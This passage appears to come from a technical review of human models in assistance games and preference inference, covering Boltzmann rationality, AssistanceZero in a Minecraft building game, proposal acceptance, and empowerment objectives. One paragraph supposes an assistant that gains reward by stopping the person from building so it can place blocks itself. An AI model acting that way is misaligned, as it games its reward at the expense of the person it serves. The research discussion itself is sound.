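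Suppose θ is the value of coffee minus the value of tea, the robot assumes β = 1, and the true θ is 1. The model predicts that the person has coffee on 73% of mornings, but they actually have it on 68%. The robot then estimates θ at 0.75, an error of 0.25. If θ must lie between −3 and 3, c is 0.045 and the bound on the error is 0.53. If θ can be anywhere between −10 and 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the bound rises to almost 17, which makes it practically useless.

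That sensitivity to the range largely reconciles the two sets of results. The curvature c is small when some preferences would make an action very rare, and rare actions caused the failure in the water glass example. Hong and colleagues' bound is therefore most useful when people often choose between options of fairly similar value.

Hong and colleagues also assume that only one θ fits the data best, which excludes the bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. They add that two sets of parameters can be very close together when the preferences are opposite, or very far apart when they are equivalent. These criticisms are fair if the bound is meant as a general guarantee, but they have less force for a robot with a few well-chosen features, where the designer can check whether different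 values of θ predict different behaviour.

Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular biases. If the person and the robot differ only in their discount factors, γ* and γ̃, the KL divergence is at most 2|A|R_max|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)), where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, this allows a divergence of up to 360, whereas the divergence in the coffee example was 0.006. The formula shows that the harm shrinks as the two factors approach each other, but it is too loose for a designer to work out how close they need to be.

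### What happened with human data

Hong and colleagues then measured how the errors grow in practice. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad, simulated players either misjudged the strength of their engines or were still learning to fly. The robot had to infer the goal's value in the grid worlds and the pad's location in Lunar Lander. In every case, a small error in the human model led to a small error in the inferred reward, with no sign of the worst case.

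The last experiment used games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the ten players' combined games and used it as the true human. The robot's model of the human was a mixture of this program and a near-optimal player. As the program's share of the mixture rose, the robot estimated the pad's location more accurately.

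This is encouraging, and it uses real human errors, unlike most work on learning biases. But every improvement to the model came from mixing in more of the right answer, so the last step was bound to succeed. Someone building a better model of a person doesn't have that answer, and may improve the model's predictions in ways unrelated to preferences, as in the mazes of Shah and colleagues. The robot also had to infer only one number. A harder test would give the robot several competing human models, none containing the people's own data, and check whether it located the pad better when using the models that better predicted new players.

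## Do richer human models produce better assistants?

Researchers can test whether a better human model makes a better assistant by building several assistants that differ only in their human model and seeing which helps people most. They have tried to improve on the simple Boltzmann model by applying it to more kinds of behaviour, allowing for mistakes that people repeat, and fitting the model to recordings of real people.

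### One rule for many kinds of feedback

People don't only show what they want by doing a task. They also push a robot's arm aside, tell it to keep off the rug, or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all of these as choices and apply the Boltzmann formula to each. The designer has to supply a choice set C, which lists the options the person had, and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do. The translation is necessary because a reward function r can score a robot's course of action but not a sentence or a push. The probability of choosing option c is then

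P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

| Feedback | The person's options | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| comparing two plans | either plan | the plans themselves |
| switching off | press the switch or do nothing | the robot stops where it is, or carries on |
| an instruction | anything the person could have said | all the plans that comply with it, equally likely |
| a push | any push the person could have given | the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
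| reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | what the robot did, or what the person expected it to do |

What a robot should infer from an instruction depends largely on the choice set, the options the person could have chosen from. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The last row of the table reflects studies in which human trainers tended to reward and punish a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations.

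Because the same formula describes every kind of feedback, a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations gave the most information when the robot had little, and comparisons were better for fine-tuning later. The simulated people never made mistakes.

This approach gives the robot more evidence but doesn't change its assumption about how people make mistakes. It also adds a source of error, because the robot can be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose someone takes tea, and the robot thinks that coffee was available too. With β = 1 and a drink worth 1 if the person wants it and 0 otherwise, the odds that they prefer tea rise from 1:1 to 2.7:1. If there was no coffee, the odds should have stayed at 1:1. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may get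 an unstated choice set wrong, and that a robot with a faulty human model may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

They also offer a new justification for the Boltzmann rule. Suppose we know only that a person settles for "good enough", and that their choices fall short of the best option by ε on average. Of all the distributions consistent with this, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy. Ziebart and colleagues applied the same maximum-entropy criterion to taxi routes. A smaller ε corresponds to a higher β. In the kitchen example, an average shortfall of 0.27 gives β = 1.

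The argument is correct for a single choice, but it doesn't justify using the same β for different choices. If the right drink were worth only half a unit more than the wrong one, a person with the same shortfall of 0.27 would choose the wrong drink more than half the time, so β would be negative. Someone who is always satisfied with the same shortfall therefore doesn't have a constant β.

### Mistakes that people repeat

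The Boltzmann model also treats mistakes as independent of each other. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who has taken a longer route to work four days in a row. If the robot already knows that the person just wants to get to work, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, as confidently as it did on the first.

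Their solution is to apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of separate actions or trips:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the person's expected total reward from following policy π. The robot starts with this distribution and updates it with Bayes' rule as it watches the person.

Suppose a person has one of two policies, a habit of going left or a habit of going right, and follows it nine times out of ten. If the habit of going right is worth two units more in total and β = 1, the robot starts with odds of e², or 7.4 to 1, that the person has that habit, so it assigns a probability of about 80% to the person going right on the first day. After the person goes left once, the robot assigns 54% to their going left the next day, and after they have gone left four times, it assigns 90%. A robot that treated each day as a separate choice would still assign only 20% to their going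 left.

Real tasks have infinitely many possible policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random lists of numbers into policies that scored well but differed from each other. They then trained a second network on 50,000 of these policies to predict a player's next action from earlier actions.

They tested the predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. The standard Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained to imitate other recorded players, although its only human data came from the current player in a game of about three minutes.

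Part of the difference came from players standing still, which accounted for most of the recorded actions. When the researchers excluded those actions, the standard model did better, but still worse than the other two. The exclusion was important because a model that took no account of the game's goal had also looked good without it, mainly by predicting that players would stand still.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained a robot partner with each human model and paired it with a program that imitated human players. In all three kitchen layouts, the partner trained with the new model did better than the one trained with the Boltzmann model. Giving the partner a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, which they suggest may be because partners with memory are hard to train. But a partner without memory can't learn an individual's habits, so its advantage must have come from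 something else, probably practising with more varied players.

Both players in Overcooked know that they are making soup, so this robot had no preferences to infer. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to help with inferring preferences too, but Milli and Dragan's results show that better predictions don't guarantee better inference.

The new model could also make a robot much less certain about what people want. Suppose someone makes coffee ten mornings in a row. With β = 1 and independent choices, the odds that they prefer coffee to tea are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. Suppose instead that they chose a drink once, with a 0.73 probability of choosing the one they prefer, and have made it out of habit ever since. The ten coffees then reflect only one choice, and the odds are 2.7 to 1.

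### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues took the third approach and fitted human models to recordings. They used a building game based on Minecraft, in which players place and break blocks. The person sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer what to build from the person's actions. In assistance-game notation, θ is the finished house.

The game takes place in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with ten types of block (counting air), and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Earlier studies of assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals. Each block correctly placed or broken earns the team one point, and each mistake loses one. (The reward formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign.) Some help, such as digging out the foundations once the person has outlined them, requires little knowledge of the plan, but helping with decorations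 requires a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points. The shared reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But they point out that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

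Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and can calculate what a move leads to, but an assistant knows neither the plan nor what the person will do next. The network in AssistanceZero therefore has four outputs:

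- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- how much reward to expect from here on
- how likely each type of block is at each place in the finished house
- what the person will probably do next

To choose an action, the assistant simulates possible futures. In each one, it tries an action, samples the person's response from its predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses it considers possible. After each batch of training games, the algorithm adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search results, the rewards that followed, the actual plan and the person's actual actions.

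The human model in this procedure is the simulated person the assistant trains with, not an explicit formula for π_H. The network learns to interpret that simulated person's actions, so if real people build differently, it may misinterpret their actions.

With one simulated person, based on imitation, the algorithms compared as follows:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
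|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with search turned off after training, so the extra computation during play doesn't explain its advantage. Because the simulated person was the same in every row, the table is good evidence for the algorithm but doesn't help us choose between human models.

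### Eight human models

To compare human models, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. The researchers then made eight human models. Two learned to maximise reward without using the recordings, one with AlphaZero and the other with PPO plus some added randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational person. Three imitated the recorded players through behaviour cloning (BC). The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitation model and searches ahead for actions that are both rewarding and typical of people.

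The table shows each model's error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) and how much of a house it built alone in ten minutes.

| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with assistant | Built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| BC, games played alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% |
| BC, games with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% |
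| BC, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| piKL, games played alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% |
| piKL, games with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| real people | – | – | 80% |

The models that maximise reward build much faster than people and predict them very badly. The imitation models predict people best but build too slowly, probably because small errors lead them into situations the recordings don't cover. The piKL models predict slightly less well than the imitation models and build at about human speed. However, the researchers chose how far piKL should depart from imitation partly by looking for a setting that matched human speed, so this match isn't a successful prediction.

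They then used AssistanceZero to train one assistant with each human model, and paired every assistant with each of the eight models for 100 games. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, both at getting houses finished and at saving the person work, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Since every assistant was trained with the same algorithm, the human model must have made the difference.

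This is the clearest evidence in this line of work that replacing a near-optimal or Boltzmann-rational model of a person with a more realistic one improves an assistant. An important limitation is that all the partners were simulated, and six of the eight came from the same 18 recordings. An assistant trained with one of those six therefore had an advantage with the other five that an assistant trained with the PPO or AlphaZero model lacked.

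The imitation model based on all the games had the lowest error of the eight in predicting human actions, but assistants trained with the piKL models were better. For training an assistant, a human model that makes progress at a realistic speed may be more useful than one that predicts the next block as accurately as possible.

### Sixteen real builders

Laidlaw and colleagues next tested the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the games. They compared it with a program that first learned to predict builders' actions without seeing the plan, and then learned to imitate the expert helper in the recordings. This is similar to the early stages of training a chat assistant. (The researchers didn't test full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game.)

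With the piKL human model, the imitating assistant reduced the human's actions only from 245 to 241. The AssistanceZero assistant reduced them by 27%, to 179, and built 26% of the house.

Sixteen study participants then built the same house five times each. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the imitating assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human helper. The order of these four conditions varied between participants because people get faster as they learn a house. The researchers didn't tell participants which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed.

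Participants needed significantly fewer place and break actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Several liked that it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

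The study shows that an assistance game can produce an assistant that saves real people work in a task with an enormous number of possible goals. It can't isolate the human model's contribution to that benefit, because participants used only one assistant trained in an assistance game. Researchers could test this by having people build with two AssistanceZero assistants, one trained with the piKL model and one with the PPO model.

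Everyone in the recordings and the study was also building a house that the researchers had assigned. The researchers therefore knew θ for every recorded action and could learn how people act given a goal, which is how the human models avoided the problem posed by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The researchers wouldn't know θ if people were designing houses to their own taste.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chat assistants, with a language model playing a user with a particular task. The assistant's quality would then depend partly on whether the language model makes the same requests, mistakes and corrections as real users.

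### Suggestions that are hard to check

Many assistants propose changes for a person to accept or reject, such as edits to a document or a program. A Boltzmann robot would interpret a rejection as evidence that the person doesn't like the change. But they may have rejected it because it was too much work to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, add this possibility to the human model:

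P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]))

ΔV is how much better off the change would make the person, and κ plays the role of β. The new term penalizes difficulty. It depends on g(d), which grows with the size of the change, d, and on ρ, which measures how much difficulty puts this person off.

Suppose a robot proposes to rearrange the kitchen, a change worth four units to the person. Without the penalty and with κ = 1, the model gives a 98% chance that they accept. If d = 4, g(d) = d² and ρ = 0.5, the penalty is 8 and the chance falls below 2%. If the person refuses, a robot that ignores the penalty would wrongly conclude that they probably prefer the kitchen as it is.

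Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the proposal that reveals most about ρ is one the person will probably reject. Very small proposals reveal little because the person has hardly anything to check, and very large ones reveal little because almost everyone refuses. If ΔV = d and the other numbers stay the same, acceptance and rejection are equally likely at d = 2, but the most informative proposal is at about d = 3, where the chance of acceptance is about 17%.

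They tested an assistant that looks two proposals ahead and takes into account what it would learn from each answer. Simulated users had to reach one of four goals within five proposals. When large proposals were hard to check, the success rates were:

| Assistant | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ignores difficulty | 0% |
| assumes an average difficulty for everyone, plans one step | 20.0% |
| learns each user's difficulty, plans one step | 21.5% |
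| learns each user's difficulty, plans two steps | 51.5% |
| knows everything about the user, plans two steps | 99.0% |

Including difficulty in the human model helped, but learning how much it affected each user made almost no difference until the assistant also planned ahead. The gain from 21.5% to 51.5% is therefore evidence for planning ahead rather than for a more detailed human model. When proposals were easier to check, the two-step planner did no better than the simpler ones.

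The simulated users followed the formula that the assistant assumed, and real people may not. The formula also assumes that people say no when a proposal is hard to check. But someone shown a very long code change may accept it without reading it, and an assistant using this model would infer that they liked the change and found it easy to check.

### A guarantee that needs a very capable person

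Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid choosing a noise model altogether. In their repeated game, in which preferences can change and the assistant sees the reward after each round, the researchers compare the total reward after T rounds with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, where hindsight determines which pair is best:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × best total − actual total

The fraction 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The researchers prove that their algorithms drive average regret per round towards zero or below. If the best pair of policies would have earned 0.9 per round, the algorithms guarantee the players about 0.57 per round in the long run. No algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

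Without prior agreement, the remaining regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/T^¼, where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players first agree on a code that lets the person announce a new policy through a sequence of actions, the remaining regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The assistant has to know only its own options and the rewards it receives, and it can use any of several standard learning algorithms that adapt well to change. But the person has to record all their past preferences and use them to calculate a good pair of policies, one for each player. They then follow their own policy as if the assistant were already following the other. The calculated policies change only occasionally, which gives the assistant time to learn the right responses.

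This is a more demanding human model than Boltzmann rationality. An app could do the calculation, but the person would have to tell the app their preferences, and could then usually tell the assistant too. A real assistant is also unlikely to see the reward itself. It might see a rating, and would then need to assume something about how people give ratings.

The guarantee also requires that the sequence of preferences not depend on what the players do, so it doesn't cover someone who comes to like coffee because the assistant keeps making it.

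### Keeping options open

Another response to the difficulty of inferring preferences is to build a robot that aims to keep people able to get whatever they might want, without inferring what that is. An early measure of this ability, called empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of k outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment.

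Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this measure has no clear connection to achieving goals, and that it ignores people's limited rationality. For each goal g that a person might have, they calculate C_g, the probability that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay. The person's power is then

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. Two goals that the person is certain to achieve if they try contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50% chance of success contribute only 1 in total. When several people are involved, the robot's objective gives more weight to those with less power. Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot with this objective would tend to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes.

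The robot forms no beliefs about what anybody actually wants, but it still needs a human model. To calculate C_g, it has to know what the person would do if they had goal g. Suppose the person is Boltzmann-rational and chooses from the drinks on the counter, where the drink they want is worth 1 and the others 0. If we count only goals about drinks and ignore the discount, the sums are:

| | Two drinks on the counter | Four drinks on the counter |
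|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.07 | 0.90 |
| β = 3 | 1.81 | 3.03 |

A robot that assumes β = 3 leaves all four drinks out, while one that assumes β = 1 would put two away because it predicts that the person would make too many mistakes choosing among four. The older measure of empowerment always favours four drinks, only because it is based on what the person could achieve by using their options perfectly.

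This robot doesn't have to infer preferences from behaviour, which is one of the problems in assistance games. But its designer still has to find out how people act when they have a given goal. This is easiest when people are told what goal to pursue, as in the Minecraft recordings.

The robot may also be less helpful than one in an assistance game. Suppose there is only enough hot water for one drink, and the person has chosen coffee every morning for a year. The assistance-game robot would probably brew coffee. This robot would leave the water alone, whether it assumes β = 1 or β = 3, because with coffee and tea as the only goals, brewing coffee would reduce the sum to 1. It could still help by putting the beans and the teapot within reach. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that robots of this kind would be useful as well as safe, and they leave the empirical tests to a companion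 paper.
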